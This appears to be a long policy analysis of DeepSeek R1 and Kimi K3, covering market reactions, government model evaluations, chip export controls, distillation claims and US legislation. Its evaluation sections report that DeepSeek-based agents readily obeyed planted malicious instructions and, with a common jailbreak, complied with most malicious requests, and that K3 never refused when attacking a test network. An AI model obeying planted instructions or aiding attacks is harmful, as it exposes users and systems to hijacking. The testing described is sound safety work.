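Some people immediately rejected investors' fears. KrASIA's *DeepSeek's open-source AI roils markets, sending tech stocks into a tailspin* reported that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of a resource in total once they can use it more efficiently. The investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald called the news "actually very bullish" for chips. Nadella had a financial interest in the argument because Microsoft was spending heavily on data centres, but demand did grow as he expected.

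Tufts University's *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later* concludes that DeepSeek caused "a media storm, but no changes in investment trends". The article includes a JPMorgan estimate that the largest American cloud companies spent about $340 billion on AI in 2025. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, according to Taboga. For the quarter that ended in October 2026, Nvidia reported $115.8 billion, about twice the figure for a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres.

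Nvidia's accounts are now less reliable evidence. In November 2026 American newspapers reported that securities regulators were examining its accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* describes the inquiry as at an early stage and says it may end without charges. Records of AI use from other sources show even faster growth. Taboga estimated weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. The closed models in the table, whose weights are private, come from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

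| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US labs (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use rose more than a hundredfold in eighteen months. The American labs' closed models handled nearly forty times as many tokens at the end as at the start, but their share fell by almost two-thirds. Hardly any of that decline came in the year after R1. The Tufts article correctly said in January 2026 that American labs had kept their market share, but that was no longer true six months later. K3 cannot explain much of the decline either, since it had been out for only four days when the last week in the table began.

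The four labs' share of tokens also differs from their share of revenue. Taboga cites figures from the MIT Sloan School showing that closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens in mid-2025 and open ones $0.23. If those prices still held and all the other traffic went to open models, the labs' 23 per cent of tokens would earn them about 70 per cent of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the labs may have kept more of their business elsewhere.

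The fear that demand for chips would shrink was therefore mistaken. The possibility that demand grew less than it would have without R1 cannot be ruled out, because nobody can observe the sales Nvidia would otherwise have made. Moonshot's experience suggests that the industry still needs chips even when models are cheap or open. Within days of releasing K3, the company stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

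Nvidia's later share price would be a poor test of whether the R1 sell-off was justified. It rose far above its January 2025 level and then collapsed. On 20 November 2026 it fell 14 per cent to $125.53, its steepest one-day fall since the R1 sell-off (Ma, 2026, *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*). At that price the company was worth roughly $3.0 trillion, less than the $3.5 trillion or so it was worth just before that sell-off. By then Nvidia faced an accounting inquiry and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left. Someone who judged the R1 sell-off by the share price would have thought it mistaken in October 2026 and justified in November, without learning anything new about DeepSeek.

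### What a price fall can tell a government

A fall in a share price reflects both how likely investors think a loss is and how large they think it would be. Suppose that before 27 January investors saw no risk of a slump in demand for chips, and that a slump would halve Nvidia's value. A 17 per cent fall then means that they put the chance of a slump at 34 per cent. If a slump would destroy 85 per cent of the value, the same fall means a chance of only 20 per cent. The share price alone is not enough to tell which of these investors believed. The growth in demand since then doesn't prove that they were irrational, because even at 34 per cent a slump was less likely than not.

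The pattern of gains and losses on 27 January is more useful than the headline figure, and a finance ministry could have seen it that evening. The heaviest losses were in chips and electricity. Investors were betting mainly that AI would need less computing, not that America was losing its lead, as Andreessen had implied the day before by calling R1 a Sputnik moment. If they had believed him, the American companies that build AI models should have fallen most, but Alphabet lost 4.2 per cent and Meta rose. If investors were right about computing, governments had less reason to rush into subsidising data centres, and companies that buy AI stood to benefit.

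In July 2026, after Kimi K3's release, the S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent, as it had after DeepSeek R1. But Alphabet and Meta lost more than Nvidia, which looks more like investors fearing a competitor. The war and the revaluation of chip shares make that interpretation much less certain. A government that reacted only to the index would have treated the two episodes as the same problem.

Share prices are a poor measure of several of the dangers that officials worry about most, because they reflect harm to shareholders. Shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm if criminals used a downloaded model to attack hospitals, or if a foreign state obtained the private data that people had typed into a chatbot. Share prices can also fall sharply without giving any government outside China a reason to act, as happened when Zhipu's investors lost more than a third of their money in two days.

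## What the two models showed about Chinese AI and export controls

Share prices reflected investors' beliefs about R1 and K3, but a government that wanted a calibrated response also needed test results and some idea of which chips the developers had used. Outside testers settled most questions about the models' abilities within weeks or months. The developers' spending and chip use were harder to establish, and the dispute over export controls depends on both.

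### What R1 could do and what it cost

In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1 that a language model answers hard questions better if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI did not document its method, but Ball (2025) describes the likely one in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*. Developers give an ordinary language model math, science and coding problems and reward it for correct answers, a technique called reinforcement learning. With enough practice, the model starts to reconsider its steps and correct its mistakes without being programmed to.

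DeepSeek applied this technique to V3 to produce R1. Ball reported that R1 matched or nearly matched o1 on graduate-level science questions, a mathematics competition and a coding competition, and that DeepSeek reached this level before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. This put DeepSeek about four months behind OpenAI, but the actual gap was larger because OpenAI had already announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1 that it had not yet released.

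Some commentators claimed in the first week that DeepSeek had invented its results as propaganda. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* calls this false, because researchers at American universities had reproduced some of the results and American companies were adapting the methods.

The famous $5.576 million training figure is for V3. DeepSeek reported 2,788,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800 and priced each hour at $2. On about 2,000 chips, that is a run of roughly 58 days. CSIS stresses that DeepSeek clearly stated in its paper that the figure covered only the final, successful run. The figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, later fine-tuning and the cost of serving customers. Ball adds that it also left out buying the chips, building a data centre and hiring staff.

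In a September 2025 Nature paper, DeepSeek put the cost of the reinforcement-learning stage that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000. The cost of R1 also includes training V3, which brings the total to $5.87 million, excluding the cost of experiments.

The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the generation that includes the H800, plus 10,000 older ones, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is about 290 times the $5.576 million DeepSeek gave for V3. The figures differ so much because DeepSeek counted one run on rented chips, and SemiAnalysis estimated the price of a fleet that the companies had built up for all their work. The anonymous sourcing makes the larger number much less certain. Still, a minister who took $5.576 million for the full cost would have wrongly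 concluded that almost any company could build a model like R1.

V3's low cost was also close to what specialists should have expected. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, and that hardware performance for the same money doubles every two years. V3, which RAND rates as a GPT-4-level model, came out 21 months after GPT-4. Those rates predict that the cost of reaching GPT-4's level would have fallen in that time by a factor of

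2^(21/8) × 2^(21/24) ≈ 6.2 × 1.8 ≈ 11.

*DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also puts the fall in costs at a factor of 10. CSIS concludes that the only surprise was the developer's nationality. American laboratories were following the same trend, but they spent the savings on larger models, so their total spending did not fall.

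### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1, an update to R1, and a newer DeepSeek model called V3.1. In December CAISI added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. These are some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved:

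| Test | R1 (January 2025) | V3.1 (August 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | GPT-5 (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME (competition mathematics) | 58.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 25.4 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 16.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

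The Chinese models came close to GPT-5 on questions with short answers but fell well behind on hacking, which takes many steps in a row. R1's low scores are weak evidence of how it compared with its rivals in January 2025, because GPT-5 came out seven months later and CAISI did not test o1. The comparison between V3.1 and GPT-5 is fairer because both came out in the same month. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said of the evaluation that "American AI dominates", which was a fair description of the hacking results but not of those on general knowledge.

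CAISI also questioned whether DeepSeek was cheap. Although its price per token was low, one American model did similar work for 35 per cent less on average than V3.1. But by the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

The security findings matter more for decisions about using Chinese models than for the race. Agents are AI systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by reading and sending email. Those built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in material they encounter. When testers used a common trick to get round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese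 Communist Party claims four times as often as the American ones.

A government had good grounds to keep such models away from sensitive work, but vulnerability to hijacking is not inherent in Chinese AI. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). It withstood CAISI's tailored attacks better than other open-weight models, though less well than American closed ones. An official who banned every Chinese model because of the DeepSeek results would have been generalising from one company.

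### What K3 could do

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* announced a model that has 2.8 trillion parameters and can take in a million tokens at once. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot said the model's performance approached that of Fable, Anthropic's leading model.

Independent tests partly supported the claim. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, gave K3 a score of 57 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored about the same. CAISI had published results for GPT-5.5 by 1 May, so that model was at least eleven weeks older than K3.

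K3 did better on AA-Briefcase, the firm's private test of office work such as preparing spreadsheets and presentations from thousands of files. It scored 1543, behind Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1501. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, so Fable 5's 31-point lead means it would win about 54 per cent of direct comparisons with K3.

K3 came close to the best models by running longer and at greater cost. It took nearly an hour on an average task and, despite its low price per token, cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

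K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, appeared a week after K3's release. The testers asked each model to write working attacks for the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, all real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, GLM-5.2 24 per cent and the leading American models 76 per cent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 never did.

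The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. It never refused. The network had no defenders, so the result shows only that K3 can attack small, badly protected systems on its own. That is still dangerous once anyone can download the model, whether or not China is ahead.

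### How far behind the Chinese models are

CAISI measures the lag by treating models as students and test questions as an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Fitting this formula to all the results at once gives each model a single rating, and each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. On a question that V4 Pro gets right half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

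By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched models that were two months old, but CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The estimates differed because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek selected the ones in its report, while CAISI fixed its list in advance and included private tests that no developer could have trained on. On one private test, which involved translating programs into another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Asking who chose the benchmarks can therefore help officials judge such claims.

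CAISI is a government agency under a secretary who had already declared victory, so a foreign check on its results is useful. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025. A later estimate of 4 to 7 months appears in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. UK AISI found GLM-5.2's narrow hacking skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, a model about four months older, and CAISI independently made the same comparison.

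The gap on public leaderboards narrowed faster. Citing Bloomberg Intelligence, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model trailed the best American one on LiveBench by 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after September. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. In late October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026) ranked it fourth, three points behind the leader. Less than six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points.

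| Published | Test | Best Chinese model tested | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | CAISI, overall ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | Import AI, British hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | 凤凰网, LiveBench | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 per cent |
| October 2026 | 박, Intelligence Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 points |
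| December 2026 | EconoTimes, Intelligence Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 to 12 points |

New American releases or a change in the tests that make up the index could explain the jump between October and December. Either way, the gap shrinks when a Chinese company publishes a model and grows when an American company does. Salience shocks happen when the gap is smallest, so officials who measure it during a shock will think China is closer than it usually is.

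The best estimate for 2026 is that Chinese models lag American ones by about four to eight months in general ability, and by much more in writing software attacks. The lag in general ability is probably shrinking. Shen reported talk of a lag of "weeks" after K3 came out, but no government test supported that.

### How DeepSeek got its chips

The Biden administration's rule of 7 October 2022 restricted exports of AI chips to China only if they exceeded limits on both total processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Interconnect speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that must constantly share results. According to CSIS, officials expected the rule to leave Chinese customers with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, because they assumed the company would need years to design a new product just below one of the limits.

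Nvidia adapted to the export controls almost immediately. Its chips contain tiny fuses that the company can blow after manufacture to switch off faulty parts. Nvidia used these fuses to slow finished A100 chips' connections to other chips, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them to China as the A800. It slightly re-engineered the newer H100 to make the H800. These chips were so close to the originals that Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle the originals.

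Government officials understood the mistake by December 2022, but the Commerce Department did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the twelve months after October 2022, though that included products unrelated to AI. High-Flyer had also bought more than 10,000 A100s before there were any limits.

Experts disagree about how much the H800's slower connections mattered. RAND and Ball say it matched the H100. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same result. He had a motive to complain, but V3's design partly supports him. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of DeepSeek's innovations make sense only for engineers working with limited connection speed.

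A similar alarm had arisen in August 2023, two months before the correction, when the Chinese electronics company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip, which American restrictions should have put out of reach. Thibaut (2025), in *What DeepSeek’s breakthrough says (and doesn’t say) about the ‘AI race’*, explains that Chinese companies had stockpiled the necessary machines from the Dutch manufacturer ASML before the restrictions began. Chinese buyers also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory between July 2024, when reports appeared that Washington would restrict it, and December, when the rule was issued.

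After October 2023 Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. RAND calculates that the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance. But the H20's fast memory made it good at running finished models, and such memory matters most for models like R1 that write long chains of reasoning. Nvidia could still legally sell the H20 to China when R1 came out. Large-scale smuggling had also begun. In mid-2024 reporters for The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks that each claimed to have completed deals worth over $100 million.

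R1 alarmed Washington about H800 sales to China, an error that officials had corrected fifteen months earlier. They had underreacted to that problem, knowing about it for nearly a year before they acted. In January 2025 the unresolved problems were the H20, smuggling, and Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries.

### Did R1 show that the controls had failed?

Two days after the sell-off, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that, if DeepSeek's cost claims were accurate, the controls might be speeding up China's progress. DeepSeek's engineers could not solve problems by adding hardware, so they found more efficient methods, which American companies with plenty of chips feel little pressure to do. Brookings expects China to make its own advanced chips eventually, and it will then have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Chinese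 companies also got around the controls by buying chips on the black market and renting computing abroad.

The Internet Governance Project went further and called DeepSeek the clearest failure of a policy that had already failed with Huawei and TikTok. It questions the policy's aim as well as its method, arguing that the United States cannot steer an economy almost as large as its own and that Americans gain nothing from holding back the development of 17 per cent of the world's people. In its view, companies rather than nations compete in AI, and most Americans have no reason to care whether the best chatbot comes from Beijing or Silicon Valley. Evidence about chips cannot refute this argument, because it would apply even if the controls worked perfectly. The argument is weakest on military uses and hacking, which it hardly discusses.

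RAND, CSIS and FAI reply that DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the faulty rule had let through, so R1 is not evidence of what a working rule would do. They also reject the idea that a shortage of chips explains DeepSeek's efficiency, because every laboratory tries to save computing power and High-Flyer did so before any controls existed. RAND adds that if fewer chips led to better research, the poorest start-ups would lead the field.

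CSIS also argues that because Nvidia could not meet demand, every chip it did not sell to China went to another customer, usually an American one. It adds that Chinese firms might be ahead by now if they had been free to buy the chips. Liang said in July 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The Brookings article shows convincingly that scarcity changed what Chinese engineers worked on, but it doesn't show that the controls backfired. That would require evidence that China would be further behind today if its companies had been able to buy all the chips they wanted, and neither R1 nor anything else in the article provides it.

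The defenders' argument has a different weakness, because it is hard to disprove. They attributed Huawei's phone to stockpiled chipmaking machines and R1 to stockpiled chips, and they could attribute any later success to a new leak. If every failure counts as a gap in enforcement, no evidence can show that the policy itself has failed. CSIS is more careful than most defenders, saying that controls can at best slow China.

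### What has happened since

Defenders of the controls predicted that the effects would come later. FAI wrote in January 2025 that the controls had not yet had time to take effect, and that the American lead in hardware would become "clear and compounding" as Chinese stockpiles aged. Ball thought the gap between the two countries' models could widen as Nvidia's new Blackwell chips came into wider use. Thibaut cited researchers who expected the effect in a couple of years, which is about now.

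The gap between American and Chinese models has instead narrowed on every measure with enough data over time to compare. This is evidence against the more confident predictions, but it isn't conclusive, because Washington repeatedly loosened its chip controls. Chinese companies may also have used banned chips or copied American models. Any of these could have narrowed the gap even if effective controls would have widened it.

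There is better evidence that the controls changed the direction of Chinese research. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often developers copied open-source language-model projects on GitHub. Around major American policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per Chinese-linked project and by 0.012 per American-linked one. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also put relatively more effort into making models smaller and cheaper to run. These findings are associations, and ChatGPT appeared within two months of the October 2022 rule, so the boom in language models could explain some of the change. The study also does not measure whether China gained or lost overall.

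K3 fits the Brookings account poorly. We would not expect a company forced into frugality to release the largest open-weight model in the world and let it work for an hour on each task. Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions, like DeepSeek's after R1, also suggests a shortage of chips. K3 doesn't help defenders of export controls either, since Moonshot clearly found enough chips to train it.

Better evidence would come from records of which chips Chinese companies used and how much computing each model took. Researchers could then compare Chinese and American models of the same date and ability, or Chinese companies that had many chips with those that had few. Until then, the best guide is how the companies behave. They pay smugglers, rent machines abroad and complain about shortages, which suggests that the controls more likely slowed China than helped it, though by less than their supporters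 had promised. This evidence is not conclusive, because each company might want more chips even if Chinese researchers as a whole learned more from having fewer.

### Distillation and banned chips

On 29 January 2025 OpenAI told the New York Times that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models". Users could see some evidence for themselves, because DeepSeek's models sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. CSIS considers the case quite strong, and Ball thinks it likely that DeepSeek trained V3 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In connection with its Nature paper, DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning and said that the web pages it used to train V3 happened to contain many answers written by OpenAI's models.

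A model that had learned from such pages could also call itself ChatGPT. This mistake is likely under either explanation, so it is weak evidence of deliberate copying. OpenAI's account records would be much stronger evidence.

In February 2026 Anthropic published figures from its records, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic competes with these companies and outsiders cannot inspect its logs, but its specific figures are easier to contest than a general suspicion would be.

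Six days after K3 came out, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable (Stan 2026, *White House*). The timing limits how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic had released Fable only in June, and The Straits Times reports that the US government abruptly withdrew it a month before K3's launch. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly to build one.

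The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why K3 is weaker at hacking than at other tasks. This could happen because American companies block many hacking requests in the public versions of their models, so a company copying them would collect few good examples. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with those blocks removed. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had put less work into hacking.

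Even if distillation were proven, Washington would have few remedies. Distilling another company's model breaches that company's terms of service, but a Chinese court would be unlikely to punish a Chinese developer for it. CSIS compares the problem to that of medicines, which are expensive to invent and cheap to copy. Drug companies keep investing because they have patents, but AI developers have no comparable protection.

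Kratsios also wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that American companies may not sell to Chinese firms, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He hedged only the claim about training, which matters because a company can rent chips abroad to serve customers without training anything on them.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia at the time, said that the United States should embrace Chinese AI and not ban it. He had a commercial interest in selling chips, and he was addressing the remedy, so his answer does not rebut the accusation. If Kratsios was right, Moonshot used computing in other countries, a route that both sides had described in January 2025. Brookings had listed it among the reasons to doubt the controls. FAI had asked Congress to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed the year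 before but the Senate had not.

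## What the US government did after DeepSeek R1

Chuck Schumer, who led the Democrats in the Senate, opened a speech on 27 January 2025 with brief remarks on DeepSeek, titled *Artificial Intelligence* in the Congressional Record. He said "today's announcement from China" was "precisely why I made AI a top priority in the last Congress". DeepSeek had announced nothing that day, and R1 was already a week old. The last Congress had also ended before R1 came out, so he presumably meant that R1 confirmed an old worry. He then asked for more of the bipartisan work on AI that he had already been leading.

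Trump directed his "wake-up call" that day at "our industries", not at his own government. *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump’s AI Agenda*, a commentary by the law firm Mintz, reports that he also threatened tariffs on chips from Taiwan, but Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) says he was repeating an earlier pledge. When a reporter asked him soon afterwards whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development, not a bad development" because it would make AI cheaper, according to his reply as published by the Internet Governance Project.

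Senators drew different lessons from DeepSeek R1. Ted Cruz blamed the Biden administration's AI policies. John Cornyn thought an open model was good news, if the claims about it were true, because American companies could build on it. Mark Warner doubted that DeepSeek was as powerful as claimed and wanted to keep the most advanced American models out of China's hands. Mintz saw no sign that Congress would speed up its work on AI laws.

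The US government took many measures in the seventeen months after R1's release, but R1 did not cause all of them. Officials had announced some before they had heard of R1. They were already considering others and sped those up after the release, and only a few measures began as responses to DeepSeek.

### Three bills that stalled

On 29 January, two days after the sell-off, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, or S. 321. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, the bill would bar Americans from exporting AI technology to China, importing any made by Chinese developers, and doing AI research in China or with Chinese universities and companies. It would also bar them from investing in or lending to Chinese organisations that do AI research or make goods incorporating it, which would cover many makers of phones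 and cars.

The import ban appears broad enough to cover R1's weights, which American laboratories were then downloading to study. The bill would therefore have stopped the work that showed what R1 could do. The Internet Governance Project complained that Hawley had "dropped any pretense of risk analysis". Hawley had favoured limits on sharing AI with China since at least 2023, when he and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed them in a framework for AI law, so R1 gave him an occasion to act on a view he already held. The bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it.

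The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act was much narrower and more popular. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced it on 7 February with sixteen other members from both parties. Feroot, a security company, had just reported hidden code in DeepSeek's service that could send users' data to China Mobile, a state-owned company that the United States bars from its telecoms market. *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has ‘tried many, many’ times* (Confino, 2025) describes the bill as a first step while Congress investigated. Gottheimer had asked for a classified briefing and did not yet know what data DeepSeek had collected.

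The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules for removing DeepSeek's app from federal agencies' systems. It would allow exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers, but agencies using one would have to document how they limit the risk. The bill was modeled on the ban on Chinese-owned TikTok on federal devices, which Biden signed in December 2022, according to GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*.

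In June, four House members, including the two leaders of the committee on China, proposed a more general rule that would not need rewriting whenever another Chinese company became famous. U.S. Congress' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would require a federal procurement council to list, within 60 days, all AI that a foreign adversary produces, and the budget office to publish the list within 180 days. According to BillTrack50, a company could get off the list by certifying that its AI did not come from an adversary, if the council agreed.

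None of the three bills had left committee in the latest available records. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed Hawley's bill as "Introduced" on 3 August. PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* showed the device ban in committee in July, and its *No Adversarial AI Act* showed the more general bill there in September. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Steptoe's tracker, which is selective, lists only one AI bill that had become law by August 2026, and it concerns sexual images published without consent.

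### Bans on official devices

The first restriction came before the panic, on Friday 24 January 2025, when the US Navy emailed its personnel not to use DeepSeek, relying on its existing policy on AI chatbots. Other agencies followed within days. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices on 31 January, and the governors of New York and Virginia did the same in the next two weeks.

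Kansas lawmakers responded with a statute, HB 2313, which LegiPlex's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* lists among related measures. On state devices and networks, it covers DeepSeek and other AI platforms controlled by a "country of concern". It also restricts genetic sequencing equipment from foreign adversaries. The sequencers have nothing to do with chatbots, so legislators evidently combined the new worry with one they already had.

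Congress eventually acted through the annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1532 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and barred contractors from using it on defence contracts. The defence secretary may grant waivers for research, testing, counterterrorism and critical missions. Section 6604 required the director of national intelligence to write standards within 60 days for removing the DeepSeek app from the intelligence agencies' most sensitive systems, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

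The enacted text of Section 1532, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, requires the removal only of AI from DeepSeek, its parent High-Flyer, and companies that High-Flyer funds, supports or owns at least a fifth of. For other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, the defence secretary only has to "consider issuing" guidance, so the compulsory part does not cover a Moonshot model such as Kimi K3. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe the section more broadly, as a ban on AI from those four countries.

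Section 1532 is also broader than the House bill because it applies to any AI that DeepSeek developed, including a copy of R1 on a contractor's own servers with no link to China. The House bill and Section 6604 apply to DeepSeek's app, which sends data to the company. The broader scope makes sense if the worry is the model's behaviour. Less than three months earlier, CAISI had reported that agents built on DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack than those built on American ones. But Section 1532 doesn't make clear whether the ban covers a model that an American company has adapted from R1.

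Lawmakers had used this design before. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security* gives Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which banned telecoms equipment associated with Huawei, as the best-known example. On 29 January, the day Hawley introduced his bill, Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee leaders behind the June bill, had asked the White House to bar federal purchases of Chinese AI. Even a narrow version took almost eleven months to become law.

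### The diffusion rule

The week before R1 came out, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. It limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy, exempted eighteen close allies, and kept the existing bans on China and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

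On 13 May the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would burden American companies and offend the dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Nvidia had attacked the rule since the day Biden's officials announced it. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on 13 May, and Nvidia announced a large sale of chips to a Saudi state-backed company that day. Lobbying and Gulf diplomacy explain the decision well, but R1 does not, because those who thought DeepSeek had found gaps in the controls wanted more rules about third countries.

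The department issued guidance that day warning companies not to let American chips train Chinese AI models, but it published no replacement rule. Thirteen months later, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that officials were neither enforcing the old rule nor offering a new one, which may have allowed Chinese companies to obtain chips outside China. Kratsios later accused Moonshot of using chips in Thailand.

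### The H20 ban and its reversal

R1 probably had more influence on policy toward the H20, the slower chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Biden's officials had already considered restricting it. After R1, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked the White House to review controls on the chips that DeepSeek depended on, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Hawley wrote to Howard Lutnick, soon to be commerce secretary, asking him to "update and enforce our export controls". Meanwhile, Chinese companies were ordering more H20s to run DeepSeek's models.

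In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing the risk that Chinese customers would use the chips in a supercomputer. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Jensen Huang had dined at Trump's Florida club shortly before, and some press reports had said that the restriction had been dropped, so lobbying seems to have failed. Trade talks cannot explain the decision, since Washington and Beijing were raising tariffs on each other that week. The proposal predated R1, but R1 is the most likely reason why a review that began under Biden ended in a ban under Trump.

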